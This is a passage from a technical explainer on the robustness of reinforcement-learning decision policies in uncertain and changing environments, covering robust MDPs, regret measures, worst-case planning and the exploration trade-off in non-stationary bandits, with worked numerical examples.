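# Robustness of learned decision policies in uncertain and changing environments

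## What does it mean for an environment to be uncertain and changing?

A learned decision policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer program has found by trial and error. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program, or *agent*, acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) gives some everyday settings: a website recommending items to visitors whose tastes are unknown, a firm pricing a new product without knowing the demand curve, and a sender routing data packets when the delays are unknown.

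In all of these cases, the agent has to estimate the relevant probabilities from a limited number of tries, and the probabilities may have changed by the time its estimates are reasonably accurate. A policy is robust to the extent that it keeps earning reward despite both difficulties.

### Decisions with known probabilities

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},r,P,p_0)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, and that move earns the reward $r(s,a,s')$. The starting state is drawn from the probability distribution $p_0$. The model is called Markov because it assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

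A simple policy $\pi$ depends only on the current state and gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) also allows policies that depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

The value function measures how good it is to be in a given state under a given policy. It adds up expected future rewards and shrinks each by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, for every step of delay:

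$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots\,\bigr],\qquad s_0=s$$

Here $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the states that the agent passes through and $a_0,a_1,a_2,\dots$ the actions that it takes in them.

The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state is what the best action earns now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

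$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr]$$

In a small example from Grand-Clément, action 1 leads from a start state to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state with probability $1-p$. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead straight back to the start. If $q$ is the chance of reaching the good state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value of the start state is $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $p=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this value is about 3.3 when always choosing action 1 and about 1.4 when always choosing action 2.

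When $P$ is known and fixed, and there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls this the fundamental theorem of MDPs. But if $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which, memory helps, because a single step from the start state reveals $p$, and a policy that depends only on the current state cannot use that information.

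### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call uncertainty *risk* when the probabilities are known, as in the toss of a coin known to be fair, and *ambiguity* when they are not, as when the coin may be biased.

The classic illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) describes a version in which a person sees two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each color, while urn B could hold any mix. The person chooses an urn to draw from and wins 100 euros if the ball is black. Most people choose urn A.

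This choice alone may mean that the person suspects urn B has few black balls. But if the same person would also pick urn A for a bet on red, no single probability explains both choices. The first implies that the probability of drawing black from urn B is below one half, and the second implies the same for red, yet the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He still found the behaviour deliberate and orderly. He wrote that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, even though they do not expect the worst.

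We can describe such a person by replacing the single probability with an *ambiguity set*, the set of all probability distributions that the person treats as possible. For urn B with no further information, the set contains 101 members, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 100. The lowest expected winnings over that set are zero, compared with 50 euros for urn A. A narrower set can raise this minimum a lot. If the person learned that urn B held between 40 and 60 black balls, it would rise to 40 euros.

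In an MDP the ambiguity usually concerns the transition probabilities, and the set can be built from data. The agent counts how often each transition occurred and includes every probability within some margin of the observed frequencies. Grand-Clément suggests basing the margin on the number of observations, so that the set is narrower where the agent has been more often. A robust MDP is an MDP with such a set, solved for the best worst-case return.

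Instead of planning for the worst member of the set, a Bayesian would put a prior on the unknown probabilities and average over it, which treats ambiguity just like risk. Bäuerle and Rieder also start from a prior, but they penalise a policy whose expected loss varies a lot from one possible parameter value to another. With no penalty, their agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and as the penalty grows without limit, it plans for the least favourable case. For penalties in between, under some technical conditions, the optimal policy is the one that a Bayesian with a more pessimistic prior would choose, which is quite close to what Ellsberg reported about his bettors.

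### The kinds of change

So far the probabilities have been unknown but fixed, so an agent that keeps sampling may be able to estimate them accurately. When the probabilities change, older data become less useful for estimating them, and ambiguity returns.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model this by giving the transition probabilities and rewards a time index, $p_t$ and $r_t$. Time is then formally part of the state, but while an agent can usually revisit a state, it cannot return to an earlier time. Without a second run through the same period, the agent cannot explore along the time axis.

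Environments change in several patterns, which make different demands on memory. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt from their recent history without further training, and sorts changes partly by how they unfold over time.

*Drift* is gradual change, such as the slow build-up of traffic over a morning. Lecarpentier and Rachelson define "gradual" by capping the rate of change. Between two moments, the transition probabilities may differ by at most a constant times the time elapsed, and the rewards are capped in the same way. Their examples are a glider pilot in moving air and a driver in shifting congestion. The cap is useful because an accurate model of the environment now also limits how different the environment can be ten steps later. Under drift, recent data deserve more weight than old data, but old data remain useful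 for a while.

A *change point* is a moment when the environment changes abruptly, such as when a bridge closes. What the agent learned about the bridge before then becomes misleading, so it should discard that evidence as soon as possible.

Conditions can also *recur*, as rush hour does from one day to the next. An agent that discarded what it had learned about rush hour each evening would have to relearn it each morning, so forgetting does harm here that it would not do after a permanent change.

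Under *adversarial* change, rewards can follow any sequence, and the analysis assumes that an opponent picks the one that most harms the policy. This is the most pessimistic model of an environment. It applies even without a real opponent, because it covers any pattern the designer failed to foresee.

Finally, the change may come from *other learners*. If every driver in a town learns that one road is fast, the road fills up and stops being fast. Each driver's learning changes the problem the others face, and their responses change it again, without any outside event.

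### What the agent does not know

An agent may not know the current probabilities, when they change, or how much they change, and it may know some of these but not others. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume an agent that has an accurate model of the present, which they call a snapshot, but knows nothing about how the environment will evolve except a limit on how fast it can change. Besbes and colleagues assume an agent that must estimate the current rewards from experience but knows in advance a limit on how much they can change in total. The problem is harder if the agent does not know that limit either.

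Changes also differ in how clearly and how early the agent can detect them. Run and Ding place explicit announcements, such as a new instruction or a task label, at one end of this range. More often, the agent can infer a change from rewards and transitions only after several interactions, and sometimes the evidence arrives after it has made choices it cannot undo. The same observations may also fit more than one explanation. For example, a driver who is late three days in a row may have encountered a permanent change or just had bad luck.

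In many problems, the agent also sees only the result of the action it took. It can notice when its favourite option gets worse, because its rewards fall, but not when an option it has abandoned gets better. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds that less noise in the rewards makes estimation easier, but the agent still needs to monitor options that may improve unobserved.

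### Measuring the loss

Judging how well a policy copes requires something to compare it with. Suppose a driver makes 2,000 trips, choosing between two routes each time. A trip succeeds if the driver arrives on time and fails otherwise. This is a bandit problem, a decision problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. For the first 1,000 trips, the success rate is 80% on route A and 60% on route B. For the remaining 1,000, it falls to 30% on route A and stays at 60% on route B.

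A policy trained on the early trips and then frozen keeps choosing route A. Its expected number of successes is 800 before the change and 300 after it, for a total of 1,100. Always taking B would give 1,200, so B is the best fixed route. The best sequence is to take A before the change and B after it, which gives 800 + 600 = 1,400.

*Static regret* is the reward lost compared with the best single policy kept throughout, here 1,200 − 1,100 = 100. *Dynamic regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy for each moment, here 1,400 − 1,100 = 300. Write $\mu_t^k$ for the expected reward of route $k$ on trip $t$, and $a_t$ for the route that the driver takes. Then, in expectation over the driver's choices,

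$$\text{static regret}=\max_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^k-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{a_t},\qquad \text{dynamic regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\mu_t^k-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{a_t}$$

The formulas for static and dynamic regret differ only in whether they use the single best route for all trips or the best route for each trip. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes that dynamic regret is therefore never smaller than static regret.

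| Policy | Expected successes | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to A | 1,100 | 100 | 300 |
| Keep to B | 1,200 | 0 | 200 |
| A, then B from 100 trips after the change | 1,370 | −170 | 30 |
| A, then B at once | 1,400 | −200 | 0 |

The second row shows the weakness of static regret in a changing environment. Always choosing B gives zero static regret but still misses 200 available successes. Besbes and colleagues point out that the gap between the two standards can grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so low static regret does not guarantee low dynamic regret.

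The standard can also fall between static and dynamic. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) compares the agent with an ideal player that knows all the expected rewards but may change actions only a limited number of times. This matches the static standard if the player may never change actions, and the dynamic standard if it may change on every trip. In the example of the two routes, a single change is enough to reach 1,400.

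The same idea applies to problems with states as well as actions, usually episode by episode. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) sums each episode's shortfall against the optimal policy for that episode's dynamics. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites while the sites change, does much the same under its own training objective.

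Dynamic regret is a demanding standard, and under arbitrary change no agent can come near it. Any guarantee needs a limit on the change. The common choice is a *variation budget* $V_T$, an upper limit on the total change over the whole period. In the form that Besbes and colleagues use, one takes the largest change in any action's expected reward from each step to the next, and adds these up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\right|\le V_T$$

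The change at trip 1,000 uses up the two routes' entire budget of 0.5. The same budget would also cover a decline of A in equal steps from 80% on the first trip to 30% on the last. A frozen policy would again expect 1,100 successes from A, and its static regret would again be 100. But the best sequence, which switches from A to B after about 800 trips, would bring about 1,280 successes, so the dynamic regret would be about 180 instead of 300. The budget limits how much harm change can do, but the actual harm also depends on how the change is spread over the trips.

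In an MDP, both the rewards and the transition probabilities can change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate variation budget for each, while Run and Ding add the two together, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

Besbes and colleagues proved that with $K$ actions and a variation budget $V_T$ between $1/K$ and $T/K$, every policy has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least the order of $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their argument divides the $T$ steps into blocks of $\Delta$ steps. In each block, one action, drawn at random, is better than the rest by a small margin $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, a block is too short for the agent to identify the better action reliably, and what it learns doesn't help in the next block because the better action is drawn again. Ignoring $K$, the regret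 is then about $\varepsilon\Delta=\sqrt{\Delta}$ per block and $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total. The total variation is about $\varepsilon T/\Delta$, so the budget allows blocks as short as $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, and substituting this length into the total regret gives $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

They also constructed a policy that attains this rate up to a factor logarithmic in $K$. If the budget is fixed and the period becomes eight times as long, regret grows by a factor of about four, so the loss per decision falls by about half. If the budget grows in proportion to the period, regret does too, and the loss per decision may never approach zero.

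### The main remedies

A driver who guards against the worst case chooses the route whose lowest plausible success rate is highest. A driver who keeps exploring occasionally takes the route that looks worse, in case it has improved. A driver who detects changes and restarts watches for results that don't fit the old estimates, then discards those estimates and learns again. Where conditions recur, the driver can instead infer from the last few trips which familiar condition holds today, and do what worked under it before. A driver who has kept up varied behaviour already knows several ways into town when one closes.

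## Does planning for the worst case protect a policy?

If the ambiguity set contains the true transition probabilities, a policy planned for the worst case earns at least its worst-case return in expectation, so the protection depends on the set. If an agent builds its set from data by a method that captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the policy's expected return is at least the computed worst-case return with a probability of at least 95%, a result that Grand-Clément gives as an exercise.

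Planning for a wider set of possible environments makes the guaranteed minimum reward more likely to hold, but it also lowers that minimum and pushes the agent towards more cautious actions. Those actions give up reward whenever the real environment is more favourable than the worst one in the set.

### The robust Bellman equation

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to 1973. The theory took its present form in 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve them with a modified Bellman equation. In each state $s$, the agent picks its action probabilities $\pi(s)$. An imaginary opponent, the *adversary*, then picks whichever transition probabilities in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ hurt the agent most:

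$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr]$$

Evaluating the right-hand side once is called a *backup*. Suppose a fast action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0, while a safe action yields 6 for certain. (These values already include discounting.) At the midpoint of the range, 0.7, the fast action is worth 7, which is more than the safe one. In the worst case it is worth only 5, so the robust agent chooses the safe action. If more data narrow the range to 0.65–0.75, the worst case rises to 6.5 and the robust agent switches to the fast action, even though the midpoint is still 0.7. Its choice depends only on whether the lower end of the range exceeds 0.6.

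On average, the agent gets 1 more per decision by playing safe if the true probability is 0.5, 1 less if it is 0.7, and 3 less if it is 0.9.

To solve the equation, the agent starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly performs a backup in every state. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ about 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth. The values converge for practically any ambiguity set, but the set's shape determines whether they converge to the true worst-case returns.

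### Why the worst case must split up by state

Suppose a driver has to cross two bridges, and a road crew is working on one of them, but the driver doesn't know which. A crossing goes smoothly with probability 0.5 at the crew's bridge and 0.9 at the other. Wherever the crew is, the chance of two smooth crossings is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst case separately in each state, so it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if the crew were on both bridges.

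A rectangular set rules out such links because it allows any admissible transition probabilities for one state to be combined with any admissible probabilities for the others. The equation can then be solved in three steps.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. Its actions in each state are the transition probabilities it can choose there, and its rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.

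Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because the decision-maker can choose an action in each state without restricting its choices elsewhere. Rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom, so it can minimise the value in each state separately, and its choices still combine into a single model in the uncertainty set.

Finally, when the agent also chooses, each state becomes a small game in which the agent picks action probabilities, the adversary picks transition probabilities, and the values of the next states determine the payoff. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, it doesn't matter which side chooses first. Grand-Clément shows that some policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal from every starting state.

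He also proves that the condition cannot be weakened much. Unless the set is rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added, the equation gives the wrong answer for some choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard (discussed in a later section).

A designer can always enlarge a linked set to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The floor remains valid but may be needlessly low. In the two-bridge example, a detour with a 30% chance of a smooth trip would look better than the bridges (0.30 against 0.25), although the bridges are better wherever the crew is.

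### When it helps to randomise

The backup with the fast and the safe action treated the two actions separately, since nothing about the fast action affected the safe one. *State-action* rectangularity assumes this everywhere, so the adversary chooses separately for each action in each state. If $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of admissible distributions over next states after action $a$ in state $s$, the equation simplifies to

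$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr]$$

The agent calculates a worst-case value for each action and takes the action with the highest. It never needs to randomise, and the uncertainty set doesn't have to be convex.

*State-wise* rectangularity requires independence only between states, so the outcomes of different actions in the same state may depend on the same unknown. In the small example of the previous section, suppose action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the same action earns nothing in the worst case, which is $p=0$ for action 1 and $p=1$ for action 2. But an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, giving a value of about 2.4 from the start state with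 $\gamma=0.9$.

Randomising protects the agent here only because one action does well exactly when the other does badly. If the two probabilities were independent, both could be zero at once, and randomising would not help.

When a single unknown number governs a state, as $p$ does here, Grand-Clément's bound implies that the agent never needs to mix more than two actions, however many are available. He also mentions that in health care it is hard to explain to practitioners why treatments should be chosen at random.

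### An adversary who can change its mind

So far the adversary has chosen the transition probabilities once, before the agent's first move. This suits an environment that is unknown but stable. For a changing environment, the adversary can instead choose again from the same set at every step.

This adversary's power depends on what it sees before it picks. The table gives the best worst-case value of the start state in the same example, again with $\gamma=0.9$.

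| Ambiguity set | Adversary picks once | Picks each time, before the action | Picks each time, after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ is 0 or 1, shared by both actions | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| $p$ is anything from 0 to 1, shared | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A separate probability from 0 to 1 for each action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, an agent facing a fixed adversary guesses once, sees where it lands, and chooses correctly from then on. If the adversary can flip $p$ between visits, earlier outcomes don't help the agent predict the next one, and it can do no better than choose at random each time. In the middle row, a fixed adversary can set $p$ to one half. Each action then leads to either outcome with equal probability, so the agent has nothing to learn and the adversary gains nothing from being able to change $p$ later.

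Grand-Clément's chapter on time-varying probabilities shows more generally that fixed and changing adversaries give the same answer whenever the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular. The answers also match when the set is state-wise rectangular and convex, provided the adversary must choose before seeing the action. An adversary who chooses after seeing the action is as strong as one whose set has been enlarged so that the probabilities for each action can be chosen independently.

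For sets that are not rectangular, the worst case under a fixed adversary can be far from the worst case under a changing one. If the road crew can move to the second bridge once the driver has crossed the first, the chance of two smooth crossings is 0.25, so the Bellman equation, which was too pessimistic for a crew that stays put, is exactly right. Grand-Clément gives a starker example with two states and a reward of 1 for every step on which the state doesn't change. One member of the set always leads to the first state, another always leads to the second, and mixtures are allowed. A changing adversary can keep the return at zero by alternating between the two members. With $\gamma=0.9$, no fixed choice can push the return below about 5.

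For rectangular sets, the best policy against a changing adversary depends only on the current state, so it is easier to compute than the best policy against some fixed adversaries. It also does not use recent experience. That is sensible if the probabilities can jump anywhere in the set at every step, but most environments change more slowly or less often.

### Limiting how fast the environment can change

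Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume a cap on the rate of change, which rules out such jumps. They measure change in the transition probabilities by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving some probability to a neighbouring square counts for less than moving it across the map. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, is infinite when two distributions have no outcomes in common, however close those outcomes are.

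$L_p$ is the cap on how much the transition probabilities can change per unit of time, and $L_r$ is the same cap for the rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected reward of an action changes by at most $L_R=L_p+L_r$ per unit of time. These caps define an ambiguity set around the agent's model of the present for each future moment, and the set widens the further ahead the agent looks.

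Their planner, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. Where the agent moves, the planner takes the action with the highest value. Where the environment moves, it takes the worst model within the limits, for which there is a simple formula. It lowers the expected reward by the full allowance and shifts as much probability as it can to the worst next state:

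$$\hat p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{t_0}+\lambda\,p_{\text{worst}},\qquad \lambda=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{L_p\,|t-t_0|}{W_1(p_{\text{worst}},p_{t_0})}\right\}$$

Here $p_{t_0}$ is the current distribution over next states, $p_{\text{worst}}$ puts all its probability on the lowest-value next state, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. The agent then takes the best first action, observes the new state, receives an up-to-date model, and builds a new tree.

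Suppose the fast action from the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.9 today, success and failure lie one unit apart, $L_p$ is 0.1, and the payoffs don't change. RATS would treat the probability as 0.8 one step ahead, 0.7 two steps ahead and 0.5 four steps ahead. It would still allow the fast action soon, but would plan to play safe four steps from now. By then the agent will have a new model and may choose differently.

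Each future model should lie within reach of the one before it, but finding the worst such sequence is too hard. RATS simplifies the problem by requiring only that each model lie within reach of the current one, so it also guards against some sequences that change too fast to be possible. This makes the planner somewhat more cautious than its assumptions require.

Computing time is a more serious limit, because each extra step of look-ahead multiplies the maximum size of the tree by the number of states times the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, a six-step tree can have about four billion end points. Stopping early also introduces error, which can be as large as $\gamma^{d}/(1-\gamma)$ at depth $d$ if the planner counts everything beyond the tree as zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is about 5.3 at depth six, when no return can exceed 10. Lecarpentier and Rachelson suggest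 a better estimate based on simulated runs in the current model, lowered to allow for change, but they still describe the method as computationally intensive.

They tested RATS on a small grid with a goal worth 1 at each end of a bridge and holes worth −1 along the way. The goal on the right is closer to the start. At first every move works as intended, but over time, moves left or right may slip sideways towards the holes. A setting $\epsilon$ determines which side becomes slippery, from only the left ($\epsilon=0$) to only the right ($\epsilon=1$). RATS searched six steps ahead, far enough to reach the end of every path, so it didn't need to estimate any later rewards.

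RATS always set off to the left because the right side could become dangerous. A planner that used the current model as if it were permanent always set off to the right, and did well when the left side became slippery but badly when the right side did. The returns of RATS varied less, though at $\epsilon=0$ the agent would have been better off without the protection. RATS also had the best average return over the worst 5% of runs. It beat even a planner given the exact future changes to the environment, because that planner maximised the average over all runs. The test shows the intended effect clearly, but only in a single grid designed to show it, and with the limit on how fast the environment could change known in advance.

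### Training against a learned adversary

Problems with images or continuous movements have too many states for a tree or a table of values, so neural policies need an approximation. Grand-Clément's reduction suggests one. If the adversary's problem is an MDP once the agent's policy is fixed, a second neural network can learn the adversary's role by reinforcement learning.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots, including a hopper and a walker, against a second policy that learned to push the robots off balance with limited forces. They alternated between the two, freezing one policy while training the other. The resulting robot policies performed better than conventionally trained ones when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction, and also when no adversary was present.

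The guarantee doesn't carry over, however. A learned adversary may miss the worst case, so a policy can look robust because its training opponent was weak. The argument for rectangular sets also relied on both sides choosing freely in each state. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so adjusting them for one state changes its behaviour in others. Alternating training may therefore never settle on a policy and a worst case that are each the best response to the other.

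The limit on the adversary's forces has the same role as the ambiguity set, and someone still has to set it by deciding how much adversity is plausible. If the limit is too low, training includes nothing difficult, and if it is too high, the policy may learn to do little except resist those forces.

### How large the set should be when data age

In a stable environment, the set should shrink as data accumulate. Under drift, using more data also means using older data. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026) work out the best compromise between the amount of data and its age for one-off decisions, such as how much stock to order for the next period. Their set is a ball in Wasserstein distance around the past observations, with more weight on recent ones.

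The radius of the ball has to cover both sampling error and the drift since the observations were made. Sampling error depends on the *effective sample size* $1/\sum_t w_t^2$, where $w_t$ is the weight on observation $t$ and the weights add up to one. If the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ per period, measured by the simplest form of the Wasserstein distance, the error from drift is at most $\rho$ times the weighted average age of the data. Using more old data reduces sampling error but increases the error from drift.

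In this case the best weights decrease linearly with age and reach zero at an age of $\varepsilon/\rho$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius and $\rho$ is the drift per period. If the radius is five times the drift per period, the last four observations get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their effective sample size is about 3.3, and their weighted average age is two periods. The best fixed window weights the last three observations equally. Its average age is also two periods, but its effective sample size is only 3, so it gives a weaker guarantee for the same radius.

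The radius should grow roughly as the cube root of the drift rate $\rho$. If the agent uses the last $h$ observations, the drift error is about $\rho h$ and the sampling error about $1/\sqrt{h}$. The two are equal when $h$ is about $\rho^{-2/3}$, which gives a radius of about $\rho^{1/3}$. If the environment drifts eight times as fast, the agent should use a quarter as much data and double the radius. Keehan and colleagues point out that Besbes and colleagues found the same exponents when calculating how often to restart in a related problem.

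This scaling applies to moderate drift. When drift is very fast, only the latest observation is worth using, and the radius grows in proportion to $\rho$. When drift is very slow and each observation consists of many numbers, the radius barely changes with $\rho$. If each observation records demand for ten products, for example, the bound scales as $\rho^{1/15}$, so an eightfold reduction in drift would shrink it by only about 13%. The radius cannot fall to zero as long as there is any drift, because the next distribution may differ from all earlier ones.

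Keehan and colleagues also examine an alternative that draws a ball of distributions around each observation, makes the ball wider for older observations, and keeps only the distributions that lie in every ball. Each ball is based on a single observation, so none shrinks as data accumulate. Even if the environment never changed and every observation were identical, the set would not converge to the true distribution.

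Their results do not cover MDPs, in which actions affect future states. They also assume the observations are independent and the designer knows how fast the distribution can drift. In practice, the designer has to choose the radius and the drift rate by testing values on past data.

### The price of caution and how to adjust it

Critics of worst-case planning object that most environments don't work against the agent. A policy that guards against every possibility in its uncertainty set gives up reward whenever conditions are ordinary, for protection it may never need. Some of the results above support this objection. Worst-case planning makes the bridges look worse than a poor detour, and the RATS agent walks to the further goal even though the nearer one stays safe.

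One response is to set the amount of caution based on past results. Keehan and colleagues tested this on a simulated seller with 100 past observations of demand and 1,000 customers whose preferences drifted at random. Each unit short cost the seller three to nine times as much as each unit left over. Before each order, the seller calculated what different combinations of radius and drift rate would have cost over the last 30 periods, then used the cheapest. The options included a radius of zero, so the seller could give up caution altogether.

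When demand barely drifted, a plain average over all past data did best, and the adjustable method did slightly worse because it did not always set its caution to zero. With at least moderate drift, the adjustable method did best. Across 3,000 simulations with ten items, it cut costs by an average of about 11% at a medium rate of drift and 15% at a high rate, compared with *exponential smoothing*, a standard method that shrinks the weight on each observation by a constant factor per period.

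This is good evidence that adjustable caution can avoid most of the performance loss in calm conditions and still help in turbulent ones. But the seller's drift continued at the same rate after the radius was chosen. A radius tuned on a calm period would be too small if turbulence followed, and a radius tuned to limit performance loss lacks the guarantee that one set from the theory would provide.

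Sequential problems allow other ways to adjust. RATS adjusts to a limited extent, because each new model narrows its sets for the moments that are now closer, but the speed limit stays fixed. Lecarpentier and Rachelson also mention an agent by Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) that learns how far the adversary can alter the model. A later section returns to this problem.

The seller observed demand regardless of how much it ordered, but many agents see only the results of their own actions. Such an agent may never collect the data that would justify less caution. Suppose the fast action has succeeded in 14 of 20 tries. A standard 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the robust agent avoids it. Just over 80 tries in total, at the same success rate, would raise the lower end above 0.6 and make the fast action the robust choice. But the agent stopped after 20, and if the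 environment drifts, the range of plausible success rates widens with every step the agent goes without trying it.

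## Why must an agent keep trying actions that look worse?

The robust agent in the previous section judged the fast action by the lower end of its interval, which ran from about 0.5 to 0.9, and stopped trying it. An agent that judges by the upper end, 0.9, values the fast action at 9, compared with 6 for the safe one. It therefore takes the fast action, and the new results narrow the interval. The agent keeps taking the fast action unless the upper end drops below 0.6.

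Researchers call this rule *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It works very well in a fixed environment because it wastes few tries on bad actions. In a changing environment, trying bad actions so rarely is a weakness, because a bad action may become good while the agent isn't trying it.

### How an optimistic agent abandons an action

The best-known form of optimism for bandit problems uses *upper confidence bounds* (UCB). Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, describe the standard algorithm, UCB-1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent first tries every action once. At each later step $t$, it picks the action $i$ with the highest value of

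$$\bar X_t(i)+\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\log t}{N_t(i)}}$$

Here $\bar X_t(i)$ is the average reward from action $i$ so far, $N_t(i)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $\xi$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. An action's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it and grows very slowly while the agent tries other actions.

Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and $\xi$ is 0.5. The agent picks the weaker action only when that action's extra bonus makes up the difference of 0.2. If the averages are close to the true success rates, the agent picks it about 94 times in the first 10,000 steps and only about 40 times in the next 90,000. The agent tries it roughly every 550 steps around step 10,000, and roughly every 70,000 steps around step one million.

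In a fixed environment, the agent should try the weaker action less and less often. It loses about 27 successes in 100,000 steps, and the loss grows only with the logarithm of time. But if the weaker action improves after a million steps, the agent may not try it again for tens of thousands more.

Long memory causes a second problem. Garivier and Moulines simulated three actions over 10,000 steps. The first succeeded 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 40%, except that the third rose to 90% between steps 3,000 and 5,000. UCB-1 reacted quickly to the rise because it had tried the third action so rarely that the bonus was still large. After the third action dropped back to 40%, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the first. By step 5,000 it had up to 2,000 results from the third action with an average success rate of 90%. Even 5,000 later results averaging 40% would only lower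 the overall average to about 54%, still above the first action's 50%.

### Why low regret in a fixed world is risky

One might hope for a cleverer policy that explores as little as UCB-1 while nothing changes and still notices when something does. Garivier and Moulines proved that there is none. They compared a fixed bandit problem with a changed version in which one of the weaker actions becomes the best for a single stretch of time, starting at a random point, and then returns to its old level. If $R_{\text{fixed}}$ and $R_{\text{changed}}$ are the expected regrets of the same policy in the two versions, then

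$$R_{\text{changed}}\;\ge\; c\,\frac{T}{R_{\text{fixed}}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ depends on the reward distributions. The theorem covers any policy that tries the weaker action more than a handful of times but not in a large share of all steps.

An agent that rarely tries the weaker action can be slow to notice when that action improves. Suppose the policy tries it $n$ times in $T$ steps when nothing changes. If we divide the $T$ steps into $n$ equal blocks, there is one try per block on average, so at least some blocks contain at most about one try, and one result tells the agent very little. If the improvement falls in such a block, the agent misses it for about $T/n$ steps, and its regret grows in proportion to that delay. Regret when nothing changes is proportional to $n$, so the product of the two regrets is at least of the order of $T$.

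For UCB-1, $n$ is of the order of $\log T$, so the regret after an unlucky change is at least of the order of $T/\log T$. With a million steps, and ignoring constants, a policy with a regret of about 14 in the fixed world has a regret of about 72,000 in the changed one. If its regret in the fixed world is 1,000 instead, its regret in the changed one could be as low as 1,000. No policy, even a randomized one, can keep both regrets below the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

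### What checking costs

How often should an agent test an action that it has rejected? Suppose the current action pays 0.8 per step on average and the other one 0.6. Once every 10,000 steps the other action may rise to 0.9, and the agent needs 50 probes to notice. (If rewards are successes and failures, the average of 50 tries at a 90% success rate has a standard error of about 0.04, so it will usually be clearly above 0.8.)

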